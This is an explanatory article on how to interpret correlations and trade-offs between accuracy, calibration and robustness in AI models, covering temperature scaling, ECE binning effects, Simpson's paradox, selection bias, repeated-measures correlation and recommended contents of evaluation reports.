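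### Why larger networks looked worse calibrated

Early evidence on calibration pointed to a trade-off with accuracy, both between model sizes and within a single training run. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained ResNets of different sizes on CIFAR-100. In one series they added layers, and in another they kept 14 layers and made each one wider. Larger networks could make fewer mistakes, but their ECE rose substantially. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet, a much older, less accurate five-layer network.

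The usual training loss, −log q, where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, helps explain this. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising q from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A larger network can fit the training images more closely and so become more confident on them. It also becomes more confident on new images, but its accuracy on those does not rise as much.

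Guo and colleagues saw the same conflict while training a single network. Late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, which suggests that the predicted probabilities got worse. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that increasing it kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

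### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found that a very simple correction, *temperature scaling*, removes most of this miscalibration. A classifier first computes a raw score zₖ for each class k and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before this second step:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and fox are 3, 1 and 0. With T = 1, which changes nothing, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. Cat still has the highest score, so the classifier's answer and accuracy do not change.

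After training, the developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average loss on images the network did not train on. The network's parameters do not change.

| Images | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
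| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 0.063 | 0.020 |

Before scaling, LeNet was by far the best calibrated of the four CIFAR-100 networks. After scaling, the 110-layer ResNet, which was more accurate than LeNet, was also better calibrated. Most of the calibration error that seemed to come with higher accuracy was therefore general overconfidence, which a developer can correct with one number.

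### Size brings the trade-off and architecture the joint gain

Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues asked in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) whether accurate classifiers were still poorly calibrated. They released measurements for 180 classifiers from 16 families, and their paper lists 28 models from eight families. All of these classify ImageNet photographs. The newest families at the time were ViT, which uses an architecture first designed for language, and MLP-Mixer. Neither relies on convolutions, the small filters that older image networks slide across a picture.

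Several recent model families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older models, even without correction, which contradicted the trend Guo and colleagues had suggested. Minderer and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to every model, because general overconfidence or underconfidence can hide other differences. They fitted the temperature on 10,000 images and tested on 40,000 others.

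After scaling, they found a trade-off within most families, where larger models made fewer mistakes but had a slightly higher ECE. The table gives three of their comparisons, two of which involve BiT, a family of ResNets.

| Change | Fall in classification error | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger ViT | 7.6 points | 0.007 |
| Smallest to largest BiT | 8 points | 0.009 |
| Shorter to longer pretraining of one BiT network | 5.6 points | 0.009 |

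The comparison of lengths of pretraining, a first stage of training on a large general collection of images, is the closest to a within-model trade-off, since the architecture and size stay the same. Using more pretraining images, by contrast, consistently raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. The ECE of the smallest BiT network was 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million.

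Each family had its own Pareto frontier between accuracy and calibration. At any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, and no BiT model of any size reached the ViT frontier. Changing a classifier's size therefore traded accuracy against calibration, while switching to a newer architecture could improve both.

Size had the opposite effect on robustness in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where a larger network improved both clean and robust accuracy. In terms of the Y model, size acted like acquisition in those experiments and like allocation here. An analyst therefore cannot tell in advance whether a family of models of different sizes will show a joint gain or a trade-off.

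Minderer and colleagues showed that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explains the differences between families. They suggested that the way an architecture handles the layout of an image may matter, but were cautious about crediting architecture because the families also differ in other parts of their training.

One family, ResNeXt-WSL, did not fit the pattern. Its four models were trained on social media pictures and their hashtags, and the larger ones were both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues did not investigate why.

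A later survey of 523 ImageNet classifiers, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), suggests that such exceptions are common. It reports strong correlations between accuracy and ECE within model families, but the sign varies from family to family. As models of the DLA architecture grow larger and more accurate, their ECE gets worse but their AUROC improves, meaning that their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably. In the XCiT family, ECE improves with size and AUROC gets worse, so these two measures of confidence can also trade off against each other.

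### The same models on unfamiliar images

The trade-off between larger and smaller models also depends on the test images. Minderer and colleagues tested the classifiers on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Classification error and ECE generally rose with severity, but tended to rise more slowly for larger models. On the most damaged images, the larger models in most families were both more accurate and better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling.

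The same networks, without retraining, showed a trade-off on clean photographs and a joint gain on badly damaged ones. A developer choosing a model size would need to know which kind of image the model will process.

The differences between families were more stable. Classifiers on the overall Pareto frontier for ImageNet were also on the frontier for three other image collections: new photographs gathered in the same way, artistic renditions such as cartoons and sculptures, and photographs that were hard for an older network to classify.

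Minderer and colleagues also report a strong correlation between classification error and ECE across these collections. For some families, a simple formula fits well:

ECE = a × errorᵏ

where a and k are constants for the family. But each data point here is one model on one collection of images, so the correlation partly reflects the fact that some collections are harder than others. Hard images can lower accuracy and worsen calibration for the same network. This correlation therefore does not show that making a network more accurate would improve its calibration.

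Even this relation is not universal among models that control robots. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares 22 combinations of models and sets of tasks. Two of the models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct, tended to be better calibrated on tasks where they failed less often, but two others, UniVLA and NORA, showed no clear trend.

### The number of bins can reverse the trend

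Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for many BiT models. After temperature scaling, the points lay close to a straight line, but the number of bins used to calculate ECE determined whether the line sloped up or down.

The cause is chance variation. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9. It will rarely get exactly 90 right, and ECE counts any difference as miscalibration, whichever way it goes. For a bin with n predictions, chance raises the expected squared gap by

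Var(a − c) / n

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. More bins mean fewer predictions in each, so n falls and the error grows.

The error is also smaller for accurate models, because the correctness of their answers varies less. If a model gives every answer in a bin a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For a second model with a confidence and accuracy of 0.6, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With 100 predictions in each bin, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.024 for the first model and 0.039 for the second. The less accurate model would appear worse calibrated by 0.015, although both are perfectly calibrated. That difference is larger than any between smaller and larger networks in the table.

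Accurate models therefore get an advantage when there are many bins, and accuracy and calibration seem to improve together. With few bins, the advantage shrinks and the trade-off appears. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of about 400 images each in their main results. Chance gives accurate models an advantage, so it cannot have created the trade-off they found between model sizes. But wide bins can also hide real errors, and this could affect large and small models differently.

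The comparison between families depends less on how calibration is measured. Changing the bins often changed the ranking of models by ECE but rarely changed which models were on the Pareto frontier. The Brier score gave similar differences between families. Because that score also rewards accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fitted a line predicting it from classification error and compared how far each model fell above or below the line.

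### What the better-calibrated model is worth

A user may have to choose between a larger, more accurate classifier and a smaller, better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues studied this choice for *selective prediction*, in which a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. In a hospital, for example, a doctor would then examine the image. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty, and each wrong answer carries a different, usually higher one.

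The largest BiT network had a lower total cost than the smallest as long as the model declined to classify no more than about 70% of the images, whatever the relative cost of a mistake. A larger ViT had a lower total cost than a smaller one in every condition tested. A ResNeXt-WSL model had 3 points less classification error than a ViT model, but its ECE was 0.03 higher. The ResNeXt-WSL model still had the lower total cost in most conditions.

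However, calibration has little effect on this comparison because the share of images that the model declines is fixed. The cost depends only on which answers have the lowest confidence and how many of the remaining answers are wrong. If a model assigned 99% confidence to answers that had a 90% chance of being right, and 90% to answers that had a 70% chance, it would decline the same images as a perfectly calibrated model. Calibration would matter more to a doctor who uses the probability itself, for example to decide whether a risky operation is worthwhile. Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that other costs could lead to a different choice.

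### Newer classifiers with too little confidence

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) later compared three newer ImageNet classifiers with three older ones and again found a negative relation between families. The newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. Unlike the overconfident networks of 2017, the newer models were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied.

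After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.016 and ViT had an ECE of 0.021, so ConvNeXt, the more accurate model, was also slightly better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues describe the pattern before scaling as a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six models, one from each family, when temperature scaling reverses the calibration order of the two main examples without changing their accuracy.

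The low confidence may come from training methods such as *label smoothing*, in which the training target for a picture of a cat might be 90% cat, with the remaining 10% spread over all the classes. This can improve accuracy, but it also makes the model less confident. Minderer and colleagues trained one type of network with different amounts of label smoothing. Some smoothing gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every level of image damage. Hekler and colleagues mention regularization of this general kind, architecture and pretraining as possible causes of the underconfidence in their newer models, but they did not test them separately.

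Underconfidence can look like an advantage on unfamiliar images. Models' accuracy usually falls more than their confidence on these images, which pushes them toward overconfidence and partly offsets any existing underconfidence. On a newer collection of ImageNet-style photographs, the ECE of the three newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

For the same reason, temperature scaling can make calibration worse if the images change later, even if it removes the trade-off on familiar ones. Hekler and colleagues fitted T on ordinary photographs and then tested the EVA classifier on damaged ones. At the two highest levels of damage, its ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with scaling than without.

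The relation was different again in medical imaging, where Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the architectures to X-rays, ultrasounds, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional architectures, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and the similar BEiT on all four collections. Accuracy and calibration therefore rose together across architectures, but the best architectures were not the kind that had led on ImageNet in 2021.

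### A reversal among contest networks

The clearest example of Simpson's paradox in the strict sense comes from Martin and Mahoney, because they regrouped the same data points. As well as the size of a network's weights, they measured the shape of their distribution. For each layer, they calculated the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the layer's weights. These numbers indicate how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The measure of size is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over the layers. The measure of shape is the exponent α in the formula

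share of eigenvalues near λ ∝ λ^(−α)

which they fitted to the large eigenvalues of each layer and then averaged. A small α means that very large eigenvalues are relatively common.

The table shows how each measure correlates with test accuracy among the networks trained on house numbers, grouped by number of layers. Each figure is a Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and test accuracy rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

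| Group | Size of weights and accuracy | Shape (α) and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | +0.36 | −0.25 |
| 10 layers, first group | +0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, second group | +0.60 | −0.67 |
| 13 layers | +0.01 | −0.74 |
| All groups together | Negative trend | Positive trend |

In the pooled data, more accurate networks have smaller weights and a larger α. Both relations reverse within the groups, although weight size is almost unrelated to accuracy among the 13-layer networks. A developer who relied on the pooled relations to choose training settings for a 10-layer network would tend to choose badly, because at that depth the more accurate networks have larger weights and a smaller α.

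Theory does not show which level is right. One theory of why networks work on new data predicts that smaller weights go with better accuracy, which holds only in the pooled data, while another, which Martin and Mahoney helped to develop, predicts that a smaller α goes with better accuracy, which holds only within the groups. Martin and Mahoney argue that both associations can be correct, depending on the question, and that neither establishes a cause.

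Multiplying the two measures layer by layer and averaging the products removed the reversal among the house-number networks. This combined measure fell as accuracy rose, both within every group and in the pooled data. The method did not work for the contest's CIFAR-10 networks, where the combined measure had almost no relation to accuracy in most groups and a strong positive relation in one.

### Forecasts that get worse at every level

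A relation can also be negative both across models and within narrower groups. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studied how well language models forecast quantities that grow fast and may then collapse. Its main test uses a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilizations. A language model reads a report on the state of the game and forecasts, for example, how much money a civilization will have later. It gives five values, including one that the outcome should have a 90% chance of staying below.

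They scored each forecast with the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1[z ≥ y] )² dz

Here y is the actual outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome will be at most z. CRPS adds up these scores over every possible z, and a lower total is better.

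Across 28 models from seven companies, more capable models made better forecasts for the near future but worse ones for the distant future. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality fell from +0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The trend was stronger for the four quantities that often decline during a game: money, territory, population and number of cities. Merrill and colleagues also examined the trend in these four quantities within companies.

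| Models | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| All 28 | −0.51 |
| All 28, after adjusting for company | −0.76 |
| 10 from OpenAI | −0.80 |
| 5 from Anthropic | −0.82 |

The trend became stronger within companies rather than reversing, so differences between companies had partly hidden it. The OpenAI result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but the Anthropic result could well be (p = 0.13) because it rests on five models.

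Models from one company still differ in age, size and training. Merrill and colleagues made a narrower comparison, using two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training. The models continued number sequences from 100 simulated epidemics, in which infections grow exponentially and then fall after a public health measure. The table gives the median CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead.

| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training |
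|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 |

The larger model did worse than the smaller one, and each model did worse after post-training than before. The negative relation therefore appeared across different companies' models, across sizes in one family and across two training stages of one model. Post-training made the score at least ten times worse in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. On series that grew linearly, all four median scores were between 5 and 7.

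The measure of quality mattered more than the level of comparison. Merrill and colleagues used the Brier score to evaluate the same game forecasts on a single yes-or-no question, whether the outcome would exceed a typical value. More capable models scored better, with a correlation of +0.50.

Two invented forecasts show how this can happen. The outcome is 100, and both forecasts give it a probability of 90%. The first gives the other 10% to a value of 200, and the second gives it to 10,000. Both give a 10% probability that the outcome will exceed 150, so both have a Brier score of 0.01 on that question. But the CRPS is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the first and 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 for the second.

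The more capable models made errors like the one in the second forecast. They detected the growth and raised their highest values to follow it, which worsened their scores when the growth stopped. At the longest horizon, outcomes for the four quantities stayed below the models' 90% values only 61% of the time on average, but more capable models came closer to 90% (a correlation of +0.53). Across these models, greater capability therefore went with better calibration at the upper end of the forecast but a worse overall score.

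## What each kind of evidence permits one to conclude

Correlations across finished models and trade-offs within one model are useful for different decisions, so readers need to know which question they are asking before they choose the evidence.

| Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| How robust is an untested model likely to be, given its accuracy? | A correlation across similar models, all tested in the same way |
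| Which of several finished models should one use? | The scores of those models on the same tests |
| What will more robustness training do to this model? | A controlled change in that training, on this model or a close relative |
| What will a larger model or more data do? | Models trained with one recipe at several scales |
| Is a trade-off unavoidable? | A proof whose assumptions hold for the task, or a counterexample |

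Suppose a laboratory publishes only the clean accuracy, 93%, of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. One can reasonably guess that its robust accuracy at 8/255 is above average for such classifiers, since the ten most robust in Bunzel's survey also had high clean accuracy. The same guess about an ordinarily trained classifier with 95% clean accuracy would be badly wrong, because an attacker with this perturbation budget can fool it almost every time. Even among models of the right kind, a weak correlation is of little use for prediction. If the correlation is r, the typical prediction error is √(1 − r²) times what it would be without the extra information. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.34 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which reduces the error by only 6%.

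Someone choosing between finished models doesn't need to know why their performance differs. The larger of the two networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with β = 1 had higher clean and robust accuracy, so it is the better choice for anyone able to run it. Rejecting it in the belief that higher accuracy means lower robustness would be a mistake.

A developer who wants to raise β, the weight on robustness, needs evidence from the same network trained at different values of β. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 4 on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell by about 4 points, and a developer with a similar network and similar images can expect a loss of roughly that size. The positive correlation between robustness and accuracy on the leaderboard is no reason to expect that raising β will improve accuracy, because the leaderboard's models also differ in size, data and date.

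The experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues are a better guide to scaling, because they kept β the same. A developer who scales up a similar recipe can expect gains in both clean and robust accuracy, but cannot assume calibration will improve too. After temperature scaling, larger classifiers were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones in most of the families Minderer and colleagues studied.

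One counterexample is enough to show that a loss was avoidable. For example, RLCR removed most of RLVR's calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The lack of a counterexample is much weaker evidence that a loss is unavoidable. Nearly all adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, but perhaps nobody has yet found the right method or enough data. Only a proof can rule out that possibility, and only for tasks that meet its assumptions.

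### When to trust the pooled result and when the grouped one

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains that when pooled and grouped results disagree, which to trust depends on what caused what, so greater detail alone is not a reason to prefer the grouped results.

In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Simpson's original paper, half of the patients recovered in both the treated and untreated groups. Yet treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because women recovered less often than men and made up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group. A drug cannot change a patient's sex, so the right comparison is within each sex, and it shows that the drug helps.

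The same numbers could instead have come from patients grouped by their blood pressure after treatment. If the drug works partly by changing blood pressure, comparing only patients with equal blood pressure removes part of its effect. The pooled result is then the right one, and the drug makes no difference overall. Because the numbers are identical in both cases, an analyst can't use a statistical test to decide which table to use.

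Pearl gives a test for whether grouping by a variable reveals the effect of a change. The change must not affect the variable, and holding the variable fixed must block every route between the change and the outcome other than the effect itself, such as a route through a common cause.

A developer cannot set an AI model's clean accuracy directly, but can change β, the network's size or its data, each of which affects both clean and robust accuracy. What happens to robustness when accuracy rises therefore depends on how accuracy is raised.

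Suppose the change is stronger adversarial training, and developers mostly use it on large networks. In the invented family of nine classifiers, the small network with weak adversarial training has a clean accuracy of 80%, and the large network with strong adversarial training has 88%. Stronger training seems to add 8 points, but among networks of the same size it lowers accuracy by 4 points. Network size is a common cause because it influences both the developer's choice of training and the resulting accuracy, so the comparison within sizes is correct.

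Grouping classifiers by clean accuracy would be a mistake when estimating how network size affects robust accuracy, because size also affects clean accuracy. In the version of the example with a wider range of training settings, one classifier of each size has a clean accuracy of 84%. Their robust accuracies are 30%, 55% and 80%, so each step up in size seems to add 25 points. At a fixed training setting, each step adds only 10. The difference is larger among the three classifiers with 84% clean accuracy because they differ in their adversarial training as well as their size.

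Grouping by a consequence can even reverse a trend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that American students' average verbal score on the SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, although the average fell within every group of students who had the same school grades. Schools had begun to give higher grades, so the best students in each group moved into the one above. A survey that grouped AI models by leaderboard tier could go wrong in the same way if the standard for each tier changed over the years.

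Sometimes neither result is right. If developers of equally large networks also differ in the quality of their data, and those with better data choose stronger adversarial training, then grouping by size doesn't remove the effect of data quality. Pearl shows that an association can reverse repeatedly as the analyst adjusts for more factors. In his example, students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again after also adjusting for parents' income.

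Chance can produce reversals too. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. An analyst who can group models by size, architecture, year, developer and training data has many chances to find one. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that a common cause cannot explain every case of the paradox. A reversal is therefore a reason to investigate its causes, but it does not show what they are.

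### How publication can create a trade-off

Selection can make two unrelated qualities appear negatively correlated. In Pearl's example, two fair coins are tossed independently, and one considers only the cases where at least one lands tails. In those cases, the second coin is always tails when the first is heads, but only half the time when the first is tails.

Publication works similarly when it depends on two scores at once. Imagine nine classifiers that cover every combination of a clean accuracy of 70%, 80% or 90% with a robust accuracy of 40%, 50% or 60%. The two are unrelated, but the published models may suggest otherwise:

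| Models that get published | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 0 |
| At least 80% clean and at least 50% robust | 4 | 0 |
| The two scores add up to at least 130 | 6 | −0.50 |
| The top score on at least one property | 5 | −0.56 |

Selecting models by a combined score for accuracy and robustness can create a negative correlation between the two, because a model with mediocre clean accuracy can pass only if it is very robust, and vice versa. The same happens if laboratories publish a model whenever it is among the best at something. Setting a separate minimum for each property does not have this effect.

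Selection can also hide a real correlation. In the nine-classifier family with three sizes, only the large networks would pass a combined-score cutoff of 150. The correlation among them would be −1, compared with +0.71 across all nine classifiers. A developer with a large network does face that trade-off, but readers who saw only the selected networks could not tell how much size had helped.

Regrouping the published models cannot correct for the absence of unpublished ones. The best protection is an experiment that reports every run, including those with poor results.

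### Separating the levels

The simplest way to isolate the relation within groups is *centring*, or subtracting each group's mean from its members' scores. Centring the nine classifiers by size removes the differences between sizes and gives a correlation of −1. The group has to match the question, and centring by family does not isolate within-model trade-offs because it leaves the differences between sizes in the data. All nine classifiers belong to one family, so centring them by family would leave the correlation at +0.71.

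*Repeated-measures correlation* is a formal version of this for people or models measured several times. It fits parallel lines, with the same slope for everyone but a different height for each person, and measures how closely the points follow them:

r = ± √( SS of the common slope / (SS of the common slope + SS of the error) )

SS stands for sum of squares, which here measures the variation within people that the common slope explains or doesn't explain. The estimate has the same sign as the slope. With N people measured k times each, it has N(k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information it is based on.

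Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, apply this to a visual search experiment, where people look for a target in a display. Eleven people each completed four blocks of 288 trials, and each data point is one person's average reaction time and accuracy in one block.

| Analysis | Correlation of reaction time with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within people | −0.41 | −0.66 to −0.07 |
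| Between people, one average each | +0.59 | −0.01 to +0.88 |
| All 44 blocks, as if from 44 people | +0.38 | +0.09 to +0.61 |

The sign changes between levels, but Bakdash and Marusich misread the within-person correlation of −0.41. It means that people were less accurate in blocks where their reaction times were longer, that is, when they were slower. Bakdash and Marusich take it as evidence that a person who goes faster becomes less accurate, but that trade-off would give a positive correlation. The code and output in *Reproduce Paper Results* confirm that the analysis used reaction time, not speed.

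The pattern for speed is the opposite of the one for typists. Speed and accuracy rose together within people, but slower people tended to be more accurate than faster ones, although the interval for this between-person relation just includes zero. Practice might explain the relation within people. In the code output, all 11 people have a higher fitted accuracy in the last of their four blocks than in the first. The fitted line links higher accuracy to shorter reaction times, so if the blocks are listed in the order in which people did them, this suggests that everyone got faster during the session.

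In *Frequently Asked Questions and Limitations*, Bakdash and Marusich (2024) warn that repeated-measures correlation generally does not model change over time. This limitation could matter for checkpoints from one training run. If clean and robust accuracy both improve during training, they will be positively correlated across checkpoints, even if raising β at any point would trade one for the other.

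### Telling a trade-off from a common factor

Naefgen and Gaschler (2022), in *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor*, propose interpreting within-person correlations by their sign. If two measures of performance are negatively correlated within people, the tasks probably compete for a limited resource. If the measures are positively correlated, a common factor, such as motivation or a better strategy, probably helps both. For example, clear boundaries for the search area can make aircraft inspectors both faster and more accurate.

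By this rule, the visual-search data suggest a common factor. Naefgen and Gaschler nevertheless cite them as an example of a trade-off, repeating an earlier paper's misreading. Analysts of AI models could easily make the same mistake, because higher values are better for accuracy but worse for ECE and the Brier score.

The rule also assumes that the amount of the shared resource stays roughly constant while researchers collect the data. A common factor that never changes within a person cannot affect the correlation within that person. A negative correlation shows only that the trade-off outweighed any common factor over the period observed.

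Variation that researchers observe also supports different conclusions from variation they cause. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, analysed 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found that people who spent slightly more time on a response were not consistently more accurate. This does not contradict laboratory findings that people make more errors under time pressure, because a hard question may increase both response time and errors.

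Kievit and colleagues therefore recommend intervening within individuals where possible. AI developers can do this more easily than psychologists, because they can train the same network twice and change only one setting.

### Two slopes in one regression

A regression can estimate both levels at once if it includes each group's mean as a separate term:

robust accuracy = a + w × (clean accuracy − group mean) + b × group mean

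Here the group mean is the group's mean clean accuracy, w is the slope within groups and b is the slope between them. For the nine classifiers grouped by size, w is −2.5 and b is 1.67. The relevant slope is w for a developer considering stronger adversarial training and b for someone comparing typical models of each size.

Leaving out the group mean can blend the slope within groups with the slope between them. The code for the visual-search study also fits a mixed model, a regression that gives each person a different starting level, with one slope for reaction time. The 95% interval for that slope runs from −0.154 to +0.030, so it includes zero, unlike the interval for the repeated-measures correlation. The single slope combines the relations within and between people, which have opposite signs here.

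These methods need more data than most surveys of AI models contain. Many model families have only three to five members. When the statistical model allowed a different slope for each of the 11 people, it could not estimate how much the slopes varied, and the interval for that variation ran from zero to infinity.

A common slope can also mislead when the slopes differ between families. ECE rises with accuracy in some families of image classifiers and falls in others, so an average slope near zero might describe none of them. Bakdash and Marusich advise against repeated-measures correlation in such cases, especially if some groups have many more data points than others. A straight line also fits poorly when the amount of one measure lost for each gain in the other changes along the trade-off, as it did when Zhang and colleagues raised β.

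Descent causes a further problem. Developers often adapt several models from the same base model, train them to imitate the same teacher, or use the same synthetic images. Such models tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so ten of them are not ten independent observations. For estimating an average, n models whose scores have a correlation of ρ with one another are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

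independent models. Ten models with ρ = 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Treating the 44 blocks of the visual-search experiment as 44 people is the same mistake, and it turned an uncertain correlation between people into one that seemed clearly positive. Biologists who compare species can correct for shared ancestry with a family tree, but AI developers do not always disclose which models theirs descend from.

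### Does a correlation make separate research unnecessary?

Some people may conclude that a safety property needs no research of its own if it already improves with capability. One reason is that researchers' time is limited and companies will build more capable models anyway, so safety researchers could concentrate on properties that do not improve by themselves. This argument is convincing for some tests. For example, accuracy on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A follows ordinary ImageNet accuracy so closely that a separate research programme to raise it might add little to what better classifiers would achieve.

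A correlation does not show that a property is good enough. Moeller (2022), in *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science*, points out that correlations describe how people rank relative to one another, and that psychologists often mistake a high rank for a high score. Suppose five classifiers have clean accuracies of 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and robust accuracies of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy is perfect, yet the best classifier misclassifies 95% of images under attack. The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fails on almost a quarter of images under perturbations of up to 8/255.

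The correlation may also exist because researchers worked on robustness separately. Every model in Bunzel's survey had adversarial training, which researchers developed specifically to resist attacks. Ordinary classifiers became far more accurate without becoming robust at this budget. If developers had relied on the correlation and stopped using adversarial training, the robustness would have disappeared.

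A rise in average performance can also hide the fact that some classes have fallen behind. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) cites several studies in which adversarial training widened the differences in performance between classes of images.

The argument is therefore sound only if the property rises with capability even among models that received no work aimed at improving it, and if the measure captures more than accuracy. Forecasts should also show the property reaching an acceptable level before people depend on it.

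### Does a trade-off make progress on both impossible?

Serious evidence also supports the opposite argument, that if improving one property harms another, developers can never improve both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable in some tasks, and nearly all robust image classifiers are less accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

Cresswell's review suggests that conflicts between fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty are common. For every pair, it gives examples in which improving either one harms the other. For instance, a standard method of protecting privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the model. This weakens the influence of difficult examples, which often come from under-represented groups, so the model's accuracy for those groups falls further behind its accuracy for others.

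Cresswell chose to look for harmful interactions in his review, and he acknowledges that beneficial ones exist. One study he cites found that carefully chosen fairness measures can also support robustness. The review shows that conflicts can arise between any two of these properties, but not how often they do.

A trade-off is specific to a particular network, data set and training method, and developers can change all three. A larger network can be better on both properties than a smaller one and still have a trade-off of its own, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits the best possible combination of the two properties, so models that fall short of that limit can still improve on both.

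The argument is right about developers who have already reached the Pareto frontier for their network, data and method, until one of those three changes. If the conflict lies in the task itself, there is also a limit that no such change can remove, but the slope of a trade-off in today's models does not show how far they are from that limit.

### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can tell the levels apart only if a report describes how its models relate to one another as well as how they scored. For the nine invented classifiers, the essential information would fit in a short table:

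| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| One data point | One finished classifier |
| Relation between models | One family, three sizes, three training settings for each size |
| Selection | Every classifier that the developer trained |
| Measures | Clean and robust accuracy; higher is better |
| Range | 76% to 92% clean, 40% to 70% robust |
| Correlation across all nine | +0.71 |
| Correlation between the means of the three sizes | +1.00 |
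| Correlation within each size | −1.00 in all three |

A report should name the attack and its perturbation budget. It should give calibration results before and after temperature scaling, and the number of bins used. For each correlation, it should give an uncertainty interval and the number of separate groups of models the correlation is based on, and say which models share a base model, a teacher or training data.

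Kievit and colleagues recommend plotting the data, because a scatter plot with one colour per group often shows a reversal that a single coefficient does not show. Moeller describes a proposal to report the percentage of individuals who follow the overall pattern. For AI models, the equivalent could be the share of families in which the correlation has the same sign as in the pooled data.

To support a claim that a new method removes a trade-off, a report should include results for the old method at several settings, with the same data and compute and enough repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.
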